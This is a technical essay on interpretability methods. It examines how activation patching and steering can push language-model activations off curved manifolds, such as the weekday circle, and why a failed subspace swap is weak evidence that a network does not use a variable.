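$$D(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

A single Gaussian fitted to the whole circle has its mean $\mu$ at the centre and a variance of 0.5 along each axis. The centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, while every real weekday has a distance of 1.41. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each day avoids this problem. If each day scatters by 0.23 radii in every direction, roughly what Gupta and colleagues found after removing the effect of context, the centre is 4.3 standard deviations from the nearest day.

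The table compares Monday, the centre, and Thursday after the steering vector "Thursday minus Monday" pushed it out to a radius of 2.93.

| Measure | Monday | Centre | Steered Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance, if every patched activation is there | 1.25 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Local PCA distance, evenly filled circle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
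| Local PCA distance, seven round clusters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local linear reconstruction error, neighbours not on one line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Density relative to a weekday, bump width 0.24 | 1 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| Density relative to a weekday, bump width 0.70 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian for all days | 1.41 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, nearest of seven Gaussians | 0 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
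| Convex hull | inside | inside | outside |

The plain distance to the nearest natural activation works well here, but in high dimensions it has the same dilution problem as the earth mover's distance. The earth mover's row also shows why a patched set needs the right baseline, because placing every activation on Monday, a natural point, scores worse than placing them all at the centre.

Networks may process samples from a Gaussian differently from natural activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that the lengths of natural activations grew differently through later layers than those of synthetic ones, including Gaussian samples. The difference was absent in some models' early and late layers.

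### A threshold of 2 in 4,096 dimensions

At least one software library uses the Mahalanobis distance to give an automatic warning. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a toolkit for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It fits separate Gaussians to the activations of the attention block and the feed-forward block in each layer, using unpatched runs, and flags a patched activation if $D > 2$ "in σ units".

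For a single number, a cut-off of two standard deviations would flag about 5% of natural values, but $D^2$ adds up a contribution from every dimension. If the activations are Gaussian, $D^2$ averages $d$ in $d$ dimensions, so typical natural activations have a distance near $\sqrt d$. The share above 2 is 14% in two dimensions and 95% in ten. The two models that Nadaf tests have 4,096 dimensions, so natural activations should lie at a distance of about 64, give or take 1 or 2, and the cut-off would flag all of them.

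Dividing $D$ by $\sqrt d$ would bring typical values down to 1, but neither Nadaf's paper nor the *reward-lens* project page mentions this step. The threshold would still be too high after this normalisation, because a natural activation would have to move about 111 standard deviations along a single direction before the library flagged it. Moving a weekday to the centre of its circle would have no visible effect on the normalised value.

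The covariance matrix is also a problem, because it has no inverse when there are fewer samples than dimensions. Nadaf's evaluation uses about 695 pairs of answers per model, or some 1,390 activations per component if the fit used them all. LM-Polygraph, a library for estimating the uncertainty of language models, adds a small number to the covariance to get around this, as its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* shows. Nadaf doesn't describe a similar step. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses a more careful method, which first reduces the activations to 200 principal components and then adds a term for whatever lies outside them. Even with this method, typical distances for natural activations would be about 14.

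The threshold matters because the library's reliability score depends on it. A flagged patch counts as harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in reward between the two answers, and as pernicious otherwise. The score is one minus the share of pernicious components. If the check flags everything, the score depends only on how many patches had a sizeable effect, so an experiment that finds more of them gets a lower score.

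Except in the mode that inserts zeros, the library's standard patch also replaces a component's whole output with its output on another answer. That output is natural for the component, so a well-calibrated check should rarely flag it, although its combination with the rest of the network may be unnatural. Nadaf's experiments do not test the divergence check, so there is no evidence on how it behaves in practice.

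### How much of this is curvature?

None of these measurements shows that curvature caused the divergence. Grant and colleagues did not fit a curve to the variables they patched, and divergence can occur without curvature: adding a mean-difference vector can overshoot the end of a straight segment, swaps can move activations off a slanted one, and autoencoders reconstruct imperfectly whatever the shape of the data.

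*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared the length of steering vectors with the median change in activation between natural source and target inputs. In its two chosen settings, one with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model, steering at the natural scale had little effect, and the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. Vectors that long would probably push activations outside the natural set whether it was flat or curved.

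Two papers from 2026 come closer to isolating curvature. Both divide the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest route between two points through the data, by the straight-line distance. On the weekday circle this ratio is 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday. *PersonaManifold* (2026) applies it to the personas that a language model can adopt. The straight path between two personas crossed regions with few natural activations when the ratio was high, and nearly coincided with the curved path when it was low. The paper illustrates this with a two-dimensional projection, which can make paths look closer together than they are.

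*Curveball Steering* uses the same ratio and reports that nonlinear steering helps most where curvature is high, both on its synthetic surface and in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. One of its scores comes from a linear classifier applied to the steered model's last layer. This score measures whether steering moved the activation towards the target behaviour, but an activation could score well and still be far from any natural one.

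The ratio can also exceed 1 without any curvature, because the shortest route between two points on a flat sheet may have to bend around a hole. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that patching stays on the manifold. For example, the slanted segment from the previous section has a ratio of exactly 1, yet swapping one coordinate moves a point off the segment.

Wurgaft and colleagues make the cleanest comparison. They move an activation between two endpoints, once in a straight line and once along the fitted curve. Because both share the same endpoints, neither overshoot nor a badly chosen target can explain a difference between the paths. But this comparison covers only interpolation. For subspace swaps, the edit that DAS relies on, no published study seems to have separated the divergence caused by curvature from the divergence caused by context, correlation or a subspace that is too small.

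## What does a network do with an activation that lies off the curve?

When a patch moves an activation off its curve, the later layers may produce the same answer as before, the answer for a nearby natural value, a blend of several values, or something unrelated to the variable. Researchers have seen all four in language models. Which one occurs depends on how the later layers read the activation and how many layers remain after the edit.

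### Two routes between the same answers

Wurgaft and colleagues ran the main comparison in May 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, editing the activation at the last token of the prompt at layer 28 of 32. The answer to each prompt is a weekday, a month, a letter or an age, as in "What day is four days after Monday?". They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them by answer and fitted their curve. For a pair of answers such as Tuesday and Friday, they placed 50 points on the straight line between the two averages and 50 on the curve. They wrote each point into the model on 16 prompts and recorded the output probabilities.

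Along the curve, the probability moved through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, words that weren't possible answers received more probability than any single answer.

To measure this, the researchers needed a standard for a natural output. They averaged the model's unpatched output probabilities for each answer, with one extra category for all other words, and fitted a second curve through the square roots of these averages. They then measured how far a patched output $p$ is from a point $q$ on this output curve with the Bhattacharyya distance:

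$$d(p,q) = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The "energy" of a path is the distance to the nearest point on the output curve, added up over the path's 50 points. A lower energy means more natural outputs.

| Task | Prompts | Averages on the curve | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
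| Weekdays | 49 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 84 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 48 | 24 | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 909 | 91 | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The ratios are similar, but the size of the problem differs a lot between tasks. Suppose a natural Monday output gives 60% to Monday, 7% each to Tuesday and Sunday, and 26% to other words. (The 26% is realistic, since Gupta and colleagues found that the seven weekdays take about 74% of the probability on these prompts.) A patched output that splits the weekday share evenly between Monday and Thursday is about 0.31 away from this natural one. Three such outputs would add up to the whole weekday total of 0.93, so most of the 50 points on a typical straight weekday path must give outputs close to natural ones. For ages, the average distance is 0.27 per point, which is nearly what an even split at every point would give. The curved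 path still averages 0.10 per point for ages, so following the curve reduces the problem without removing it.

Energy also doesn't measure whether outputs change in order. If an output switched instantly from a natural Monday answer to a natural Thursday answer, the energy would be zero. The jumps are therefore separate evidence, and for weekdays they may be more important than the energy.

### Which failures the comparison can show

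The straight and curved paths share their endpoints, so the two edits are identical when one natural value is completely swapped for another. The result therefore applies only to interpolation and steering at half strength, and isn't evidence that a complete swap fails.

The straight edit replaces the whole activation, while the curved edit replaces only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation, so the two might differ even at the endpoints. This shouldn't matter for weekdays, because 49 activations vary in at most 48 directions, so 64 components capture everything that distinguishes one prompt from another. The same is true of the 48 letter prompts. Months and ages have more prompts than components, so there the edits may differ at the endpoints as well as in the path between them. But the ratios for weekdays and letters are about the same as for months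 and ages, so this difference probably isn't what favours the curve.

A more serious objection is that the weekday curve is a fit through seven averages, and Gupta and colleagues found that natural text seems to leave the gaps between them empty. The output curve has the same problem. It includes points that split the probability between Monday and Tuesday, so a patched output that does this gets a low energy even if no prompt in the task produces it. The objection is weaker for ages, because that curve passes through 91 averages, one for every whole number from 10 to 100, which leaves little room between neighbors such as 36 and 37 for states that exist only because of the fit.

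"Unnatural" also has a narrow meaning here, because the standard is the model's own outputs on one task. If a model reads that a clinic opens on Mondays and Thursdays and must then name an opening day, it could reasonably split its probability between the two. That output would be natural even though it is far from the weekday curve. The energy therefore shows that the straight path gives outputs unlike those for date arithmetic, but not that the model would never give such outputs.

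Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The search bent the line towards the activation curve. They scored the match with an R² that is 1 when the paths coincide. For weekdays, the search scored 0.77 and the straight line 0.42. For ages, the scores were lower, at 0.47 and 0.24. The match is useful evidence because the search never used the activation curve as a target. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers added a penalty to keep the search away from activations of unusual length, which they describe as a shortcut. So the model can probably produce natural-looking outputs from activations well off the curve, which means a patch might succeed for the wrong reason.

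### A blurred car

The same study shows the failure in a picture, using a small recurrent network trained on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The network predicts the next video frame from the current frame and an action. Its activations for different car positions lie on a curve that bends back on itself, so the far wall and the goal have neighbouring activations even though they are at opposite ends of the track.

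The researchers moved the activation in 20 steps from a car position near the bottom of the valley to one near the goal. Along the curve, the car in the decoded frames travelled smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car blurred or its position became ambiguous, and then the car suddenly appeared at the destination.

The paper also reports probabilities over the car's position, but these are weaker evidence than the blurred frames, which the network's own decoder produces. The researchers compute the probabilities from the distance between an activation and the points on the fitted curve, so an activation far from the curve gets a spread-out distribution almost by definition.

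In another experiment, a language model read 2,048 words from a random walk over a five-by-five grid, with an arbitrary word assigned to each position. The model's activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along the sheet changed the predicted row without changing the column, but a straight edit made the predicted position jump. The model could only have learned this layout from the prompt, so the problem isn't limited to familiar cycles such as the week.

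### How the answer depends on angle and radius

A curved path avoids the inside of the circle, but in an older experiment, Engels and colleagues (2024) deliberately put activations there. They first moved activations to ordinary points on the circle, 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months, using the edit that sets everything else to its average. They averaged the rest because other parts of the activation might also encode the original day and counteract the edit. This worry seems justified, because replacing all five of the principal components in which they had fitted the circle, while leaving the rest unchanged, usually had a smaller effect than the circle edit.

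They then tested points off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral 7B, using 100 angles at each of 21 radii from the centre out to twice the normal radius, and recorded which weekday scored highest in the output. They conclude that the model encodes the day in the angle.

The experiment can't tell us whether the model ignores the radius, because it records only the winning day. Consider a simple reader that scores each day by how far the activation extends in that day's direction:

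$$s_d = k\,r\cos(\theta-\theta_d)$$

Here $r$ is the radius, $\theta$ the angle, $\theta_d$ the angle of day $d$, and $k$ a constant. Changing $r$ multiplies all seven scores by the same number, so the same day always has the highest score, but the model's confidence changes a lot. The table shows the result for $k = 10$, assuming that all the words that aren't weekdays have a combined score fixed at 5 and that the model converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising.

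| Activation | Radius | Winning day | Probability of that day | Probability of other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | Monday | 95% | 0.6% |
| Halfway from Monday to Thursday | 0.22 | Tuesday and Wednesday, tied | 4% each | 89% |
| Centre | 0 | none | 0.6% each | 95% |
| Thursday, after adding "Thursday minus Monday" | 2.93 | Thursday | 99.9% | almost 0 |

When the activation lies outside the circle, the same toy reader predicts the nearest day with too much confidence. Just inside the circle, it still predicts the right day, but with less confidence. Near the centre, all the weekday scores shrink and unrelated words score higher, although nothing in the edit promoted those words. This may be what happened in the middle of the straight paths in Llama, although the toy reader is far simpler than the layers it stands in for.

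A reader that rescaled the weekday part to a fixed length would instead respond to the halfway point with an even split between Tuesday and Wednesday and hardly any unrelated words. A map of winning days would look the same for both readers, so it alone can't show whether an activation inside the circle is harmless.

Engels and colleagues also found that a plane that works for edits at one layer can fail at another. They fitted a circle at layer 8 of Mistral 7B and used its plane for edits at layer 6, where the average effect was almost exactly zero. A second plane, found with a sparse autoencoder at layer 8, still worked at layer 6 and made the target day lead the original by 2.32 in the model's raw scores. The weekday was therefore available at layer 6, and the first edits failed because of the fitted plane.

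### Why a straight path can skip the days in between

The toy reader doesn't predict the jumps in Llama's answers at layer 28. On a straight path from Monday to Thursday, the angle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, so according to the toy reader, each of these days should be the top answer in turn.

Close to the output, a model's score for each answer is nearly a linear function of the activation. (Llama also rescales the activation before the final step, but this multiplies every score by the same factor.) At the midpoint of a straight path, each score is therefore the average of its values at the two ends. Let $f(n)$ be the score of a day that is $n$ days away from the day in the activation. Halfway from Monday to Thursday,

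$$s_{\text{Mon}} = s_{\text{Thu}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(0)+f(3)], \qquad s_{\text{Tue}} = s_{\text{Wed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1)+f(2)]$$

On a flat circle, the scores follow a cosine, with values of 1, 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90 for days zero, one, two and three steps apart. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, those two days each score 0.05, while Tuesday and Wednesday score highest at 0.20. If the scores are instead sharply peaked, with values of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, Monday and Thursday each score 0.5 at the midpoint and the middle days score 0.2. Neither Tuesday nor Wednesday then scores highest anywhere on the path, so the answer jumps straight from Monday to Thursday.

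If this is right, the jumps suggest that the days at layer 28 differ along more than the two directions of a flat circle. That is plausible, because by then the model is preparing to choose among seven separate words. It also means that treating a patched activation as the nearest day in the plane, which worked as a stand-in for Mistral's layer 5, can fail late in a network.

### A number distribution that comes out too wide

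The same arithmetic helps explain a steering result from *The Shape of Beliefs*. In the experiment, Llama-3.2-1B received long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The steering vector was the difference between the average last-layer activations for means of 300 and 700. Steering halfway in a straight line from 300 towards 700 gave the right mean but too wide a distribution.

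Whether a straight edit widens the distribution depends on the shape of the model's scores. In a normal distribution, the log-probability of a number falls with the square of its distance from the mean. If the model's scores did exactly that, averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation of 100, so the edit would move the mean without widening the distribution. The excess width probably means that the model's scores for distant numbers fall off more slowly than this. If they fell in proportion to distance, for example, the average would be flat from 300 to 700.

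The wide distribution may not be unusual for the model, either. In another experiment, the model read lists whose first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and whose later numbers had a mean of 700. After the switch, the predicted mean moved quickly to 700, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle back. The model therefore passes through broad distributions without steering when the evidence changes. The steered activation is off the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but it could still be close to an activation that ordinary inputs produce when the model is uncertain. The paper doesn't compare the two directly.

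Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, instead of up to seven. When grouped by the number of days added, the activations formed a series of circles stacked in a curved, roughly cylindrical shape, rather than a single circle. Going around any of the first three circles moved the answer through the days in order, but the outputs were less certain for larger additions. A point off the circle for easy questions could therefore be near the circle for hard ones, and an uncertain answer after a patch might be the model's normal response to a hard question rather than a sign of a broken activation.

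Following a curve only partly solves the problem in this setting. Steering along a curve through the directions of linear probes trained to recognise each mean kept the standard deviation near 100 only for means between 300 and 500.

### Where small edits do nothing

Early in a network, a moderate edit may have almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the weekday activation at constant speed round the fitted circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how the output and the activation at layer 28 changed. Both changed very little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, so the response over the full circle looked like a staircase with seven steps. When they made the same movement at layer 28, the response was much smoother.

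They also measured sensitivity directly, at points on, inside and outside the circle. At each point they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the layer-28 activation changes when each number at layer 2 changes slightly, and summarised it by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sensitivity was low in seven regions, one at each weekday, which stretched outwards like spokes with more sensitive regions between them. This fits the earlier result from Mistral. Pushing a Monday activation further out does little, while turning it towards Tuesday does nothing at first and then a lot.

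The smooth transitions in the first experiment came from edits at layer 28, with only four layers left, so the model had little chance to pull an in-between activation towards one day or the other. When Gupta and colleagues edited the weekday at layer 2 on the same date-arithmetic prompts, they again found steps, and the contrast grew steadily from one layer to the next. The smooth transitions are therefore weak evidence that the model represents the week continuously in earlier layers.

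To check whether the seven steps only reflect the seven weekday words in the output, the researchers removed those words and recalculated the response. The steps shrank but didn't disappear. The researchers also say it is still unclear whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations, so the map of spokes can't by itself show which points are off the manifold.

An edit can therefore move an activation off the curve, or a short way along it towards the next day, without changing the network's answer. If the rest of the network treats every activation within a wedge as Monday, an unchanged output is weak evidence about whether the edit was natural, and even weaker evidence about whether the network uses the day.

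### Losing competence as the edit grows

In ordinary steering, the researcher usually has no curve to follow and increases the strength of a vector until the model's behaviour changes. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a model's general competence. They edited layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, using fixed vectors and two kinds of weight change, and varied the strength $m$ of each. The target traits included psychopathy and power-seeking.

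For each question, they take one answer with the target trait and one without it, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. "Preference" compares the probabilities of the two answers. "Utility" is their combined probability, since they reason that a model that can no longer do the task would write neither. They convert both measures to log-odds. Preference rose roughly linearly at low edit strengths and then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength, fell as the edit grew in either direction, and eventually stabilised.

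Their explanation is that larger edits push the activation away from a manifold that training produced, and that the later layers decode it less and less reliably. They assume that this reliability, which they call validity, depends on the strength as follows for positive $m$, with a separate set of constants for negative $m$:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

Here $m_+$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, $L_+$ sets how quickly validity falls away from that point, and $p_+$ sets the shape of the tail. The utility log-odds are modeled as $\beta D(m) + b$. The fitted curves match the measurements with an average R² of at least 0.97 in every setting.

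The close fit is weaker support than it looks, because the utility curve has eight adjustable constants (three for each direction plus $\beta$ and $b$) and many formulas could match a smooth hump. Xu and colleagues don't measure any activation's distance from a manifold, and they list the assumption of a well-structured manifold among their limitations. Their utility measure can also fall while the model stays competent, because steering may lead it to write an equally good review in different words, which makes both reference answers less likely.

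We also learn little about curvature from this account. Adding "Thursday minus Monday" to a Monday moves the activation off the circle, then back onto it at full strength. If validity depended on distance from a curve of this kind, utility should dip at half strength, recover at full strength and collapse only beyond that. The formula allows for such a recovery, through $m_+$, but the account also assumes that validity falls steadily as the edit grows, and the measured utility peaks near zero and then declines. This looks more like overshoot, which doesn't require curvature.

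A fixed vector can still steer a model well. On the psychopathy test, adding the difference between group means to Gemma's activations gave 53% accuracy, against 50% with no steering. Vectors trained by gradient descent and added at the same layer reached 97% to 99%. Testing only the difference between means would have missed how strongly a fixed vector can steer the model at that layer.

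## How does a failed patch come to be read as a missing variable?

A researcher who swaps in a new value of a variable, and doesn't see the predicted change in the output, may conclude that the network doesn't use the variable. The argument goes like this:

1. If the network uses the variable, swapping in a new value will change the output as the hypothesis predicts.
2. The swap did not change the output as predicted.
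3. So the network does not use the variable.

The logic is valid, but premise 1 assumes that the patch installed a legitimate value. A legitimate value holds the source's value of the variable in a form the later layers can read, and keeps whatever else those layers need from the base run. Without this assumption, we can conclude only that either the network does not use the variable or the patch did not install a legitimate value. In the earlier cone example, swapping the whole weekday plane silenced all seven detector units, even though those units read the day from that plane.

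Grant and colleagues call a similar premise, that patched states are realistic for the network, a fundamental assumption of causal interventions, and they note that researchers often don't test it. But whether an activation is realistic doesn't determine whether it holds a legitimate value. Mistral 7B still read the weekday from the angle when activations were well outside the circle, and a patch can also produce a natural activation that holds the wrong values, as a toy example below shows.

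IIA can add to the confusion because it gives zero both to a patch that leaves the output unchanged and to a patch that changes it to something unexpected. When we swapped one axis of the weekday circle, 14 of the 42 pairs gave a day that neither original run gave, which could not have happened if the network ignored that axis. A low IIA with many changed outputs is therefore evidence that the network uses something in the subspace.

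### An earlier warning from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they stimulate or silence neurons to find out what a brain area does. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) argue that anyone who tests whether a variable influences behaviour implicitly assumes that the experiment won't produce a state that the system never visits. They compare the researcher to a Martian who can move any atom in a clock. The Martian would learn little by moving atoms at random, but could learn what a cogwheel does by moving all its atoms together.

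Their "intrinsic manifold" is the set of activity patterns that neurons show during a task, much like our set of natural activations. If a perturbation leaves this manifold and behaviour doesn't change, they rank the result "among the least informative" of negative results. The brain area may be irrelevant, the experiment may control too few dimensions of the activity, or it may push the right neurons in the wrong way. Similarly, in a neural network, the variable may be unused, the subspace may be too small, or the patch may install a bad value. A negative result on the manifold is more informative, but it still has two possible explanations. The activity may be a by-product that doesn't drive the behaviour, or the researcher may need to perturb other neurons as well.

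Jazayeri and Afraz give an example from the premotor cortex of mice, which helps to prepare movements. Silencing much of it in one hemisphere had no effect on the selectivity of the preparatory activity, but silencing it in both hemispheres disrupted selectivity strongly, even after allowing for the larger volume of silenced tissue. They explain this by the tight coupling between the hemispheres, which lets one compensate for the other. Anyone who had stopped after the first experiment could have concluded that the area didn't matter. Geometry is only part of the explanation here, since the intact hemisphere would hide the effect even if the silenced state were natural.

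Later work suggests that stimulation usually does push neural activity off the manifold. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, researchers stimulated about a cubic millimetre of a brain area involved in recognising objects, and made images to show how this changed perception. A scoring method based on an object-recognition program rated only 3 of the 20 images as natural. This evidence is indirect because it relies on how images look to judge the state of the neurons. Interpretability researchers can get more direct evidence because they can set every number in an activation exactly and then measure where it lies relative to the manifold.

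### What a failure supports at most

At most, a failed subspace swap shows that no subspace of the tested size, at the tested layer and token position, carries the variable separably. "Separably" means that swapping the subspace changes this variable and nothing else that the output depends on. A swap can therefore fail even when the network represents the variable. On the weekday circle, every one-dimensional swap fails but a two-dimensional one works. The network may also read the variable at a different token or an earlier layer, or two variables may share the same subspace.

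Even this claim assumes that the researcher tried every subspace of that size. DAS searches them by gradient descent, which can miss a good subspace, so a failed run shows only that the search didn't find one. The hypothesis may also describe the wrong variable.

Researchers who read a failed swap as a missing variable are assuming the strong linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode all features linearly. If that were true, a thorough search that found no subspace carrying the variable would show that the network doesn't have the variable. Few researchers would defend the strong version of the hypothesis if asked.

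### How far a failure should shift the odds

A made-up example shows how much the hidden premise matters. None of the numbers below come from an experiment. Suppose we start with even odds that the network doesn't use a variable. Patches fail for 95% of unused variables (the other 5% succeed for some unrelated reason) and for 10% of used variables that lie flat. If all used variables lie flat, the chance that the variable is unused after a failed patch is

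$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.10} \approx 90\%$$

Now suppose that 40% of used variables are curved in a way that makes the patch fail every time. A patch then fails for 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 46% of used variables, and the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.46} \approx 67\%$$

The patch and its result are the same in both cases, but the failure is now only about twice as likely for an unused variable as for a used one, rather than nine or ten times as likely.

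Repeating the experiment helps much less than we might expect. Suppose the researcher tries a second patch at another layer and it also fails. In the table, the two results are assumed to be independent, except that a curved variable makes both patches fail.

| Used variables on which the patch always fails | Chance of "unused" after one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% |
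| 20% | 77% | 81% |
| 40% | 67% | 69% |
| 100% | 49% | 47% |

If no variables are curved, two failed patches nearly establish that the variable is missing. If 40% are curved, the second failure raises the probability that it is missing by only two percentage points, because repeating the patch mostly rules out chance failures on flat variables and can't rule out curved ones. A researcher who reports failures at ten layers may therefore have closer to one experiment's worth of evidence than ten.

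Nobody knows whether the 40% is accurate. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features in their search, which might suggest a lower figure. Curvature also doesn't make every swap fail, since swapping the full span can succeed. But the relevant share depends on the variable. A researcher has reason to expect a curve for a day, a month or a position in a sequence, so a failed one-dimensional patch is weaker evidence that such a variable is missing than it would be for a yes-or-no variable.

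### Networks that store a sequence by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), by Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger, provides the clearest case of a failed patch on a variable that a network certainly uses. Its recurrent networks, discussed earlier, repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After reading the last token, a network has only its hidden state, a single vector, to work from. So if it repeats the sequence correctly, that vector must contain every token, and the network must use them.

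The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which rotated dimensions belong to each position. Suppose the target sequence is *b d a c*. The base sequence has the right tokens in positions 2 and 4 and random ones elsewhere, while the source has the right tokens in positions 1 and 3. Swapping the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base should make the network repeat *b d a c*.

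When this failed for all but the largest networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. When that also failed for the smallest networks, they looked at the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates closed sharply at different times, which gave each position its own set of units. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

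This suggested a different code, in which the network adds up the tokens' vectors, with the first token scaled largest. To repeat the sequence, it outputs the token with the largest contribution, receives that token back as its next input, subtracts it, and reads the next largest. For this to work, each token's contribution has to be larger than all the later ones combined. If each scale is 0.4 times the one before, as in the researchers' simplified model, the later scales add up to less than 0.67 times the current one.

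The researchers then designed an edit to match this code. To change the token at position $j$, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both multiplied by a scale that depends on $j$. They learned the vectors and scales from data. The table shows the share of sequences each network repeated correctly without edits, followed by the accuracy of each type of edit.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
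|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap one subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap one subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Matched edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A researcher who had only the subspace swaps for the two smallest networks might have concluded that these networks don't store the tokens, which is impossible. Two probes of the network with 64 units would have supported this mistake, since a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time and a small non-linear network 4% of the time. A probe that removed one token at a time, largest first, reached 97%.

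The mistake was different in the 256-unit network. Swapping subspaces for single tokens worked only 18% of the time, but swapping those for pairs worked 97% of the time. The code was linear, and the first hypothesis was about the wrong variable.

To check whether the swap method simply fails on small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same sizes that don't receive their own outputs back as input, so they can't remove tokens one by one. Swapping subspaces for pairs worked 95% of the time with 64 units. It worked only 18% of the time with 48 units, but that network hadn't learned the task well. The control therefore supports the conclusion about 64 units better than the one about 48.

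The matched edit also adds a vector to the activation, so additive edits don't always fail. The added vector depends on the old token, the new token and the position, which neither a subspace swap nor a fixed steering vector allows for. Extra flexibility doesn't explain its success, because with 64 units it has 2,176 adjustable numbers, about as many as the 2,016 for the rotation in the swap method. When the researchers stopped it from learning how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%.

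This code may be rare. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small networks, and it suits sequences that a network reads back in order. They suspect that transformers could learn something similar, but they didn't test this.

### A swap that fails without leaving the manifold

The small recurrent networks fail the swap for a reason that doesn't require a curve or an unnatural activation. A toy example with one number makes this easier to see. Suppose a network stores two digits, $a$ and $b$, on the same line:

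$$h = a + 0.1\,b$$

If $a = 4$ and $b = 7$, then $h = 4.7$. The later layers can recover both digits exactly, since $a$ is the whole-number part and $b$ is the first decimal. A source run with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ has $h = 2.3$. Changing only $a$ should give 2.7, but a swap along the line replaces all of $h$, so it gives 2.3 and the later layers recover $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. We can't swap a smaller subspace, because the line has only one dimension.

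If both digits are random, this swap gives the predicted pair only when the two runs share the same $b$, which is 10% of the time. The patched activation is always natural, because some ordinary input produces exactly 2.3. It would therefore pass every test for divergence. The natural activations also lie evenly along a straight line, so there is no curvature. Swapping one axis of the weekday circle also fails, but it creates an activation that no input produces.

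Off-manifold activations and inseparable variables are therefore separate reasons a patch can fail, and a check for one can miss the other. An edit like the matched one above fixes the toy by adding the difference between the new and old values of $a$. Here it adds the intended 4.7 − 2 = 2.7.

The result also depends on which variables the network has to output. If it only has to output $a$, the swap succeeds every time, even though it overwrites $b$ as well. A linear probe would miss $b$ too, predicting $a$ from $h$ with an R² of 0.99 and $b$ with an R² of 0.01, so a researcher might reasonably conclude that the line encodes only $a$.

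### A failed search for the carry

In real language models, how the model encodes a variable is usually unknown, so it is harder to tell why a patch failed. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, adds numbers with up to six digits. The variable was the carry. In 47 + 38, the units column gives 15, so the tens column receives a carry of 1 and the answer is 85. With a carry of 0, the answer would be 75.

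Linear probes found the carry in the model's activations with similar accuracy across layers, but steering along the probes' directions did not control it. Dalton then tried Boundless DAS on pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the patched model gave the complete predicted answer 12.5% of the time. An earlier version of the model, from before two later stages of training, did so for one pair (1.6%).

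Dalton mentions distributed computation and non-linear representations as possible explanations for the failed patches, the latter because Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight edits can go wrong on curved variables. He adds that the failures can't distinguish these explanations from a wrong choice of location, poor optimisation or a wrong assumption that the model uses carries at all. He doesn't conclude that the model encodes a carry but doesn't use it, though the failures could easily be read that way.

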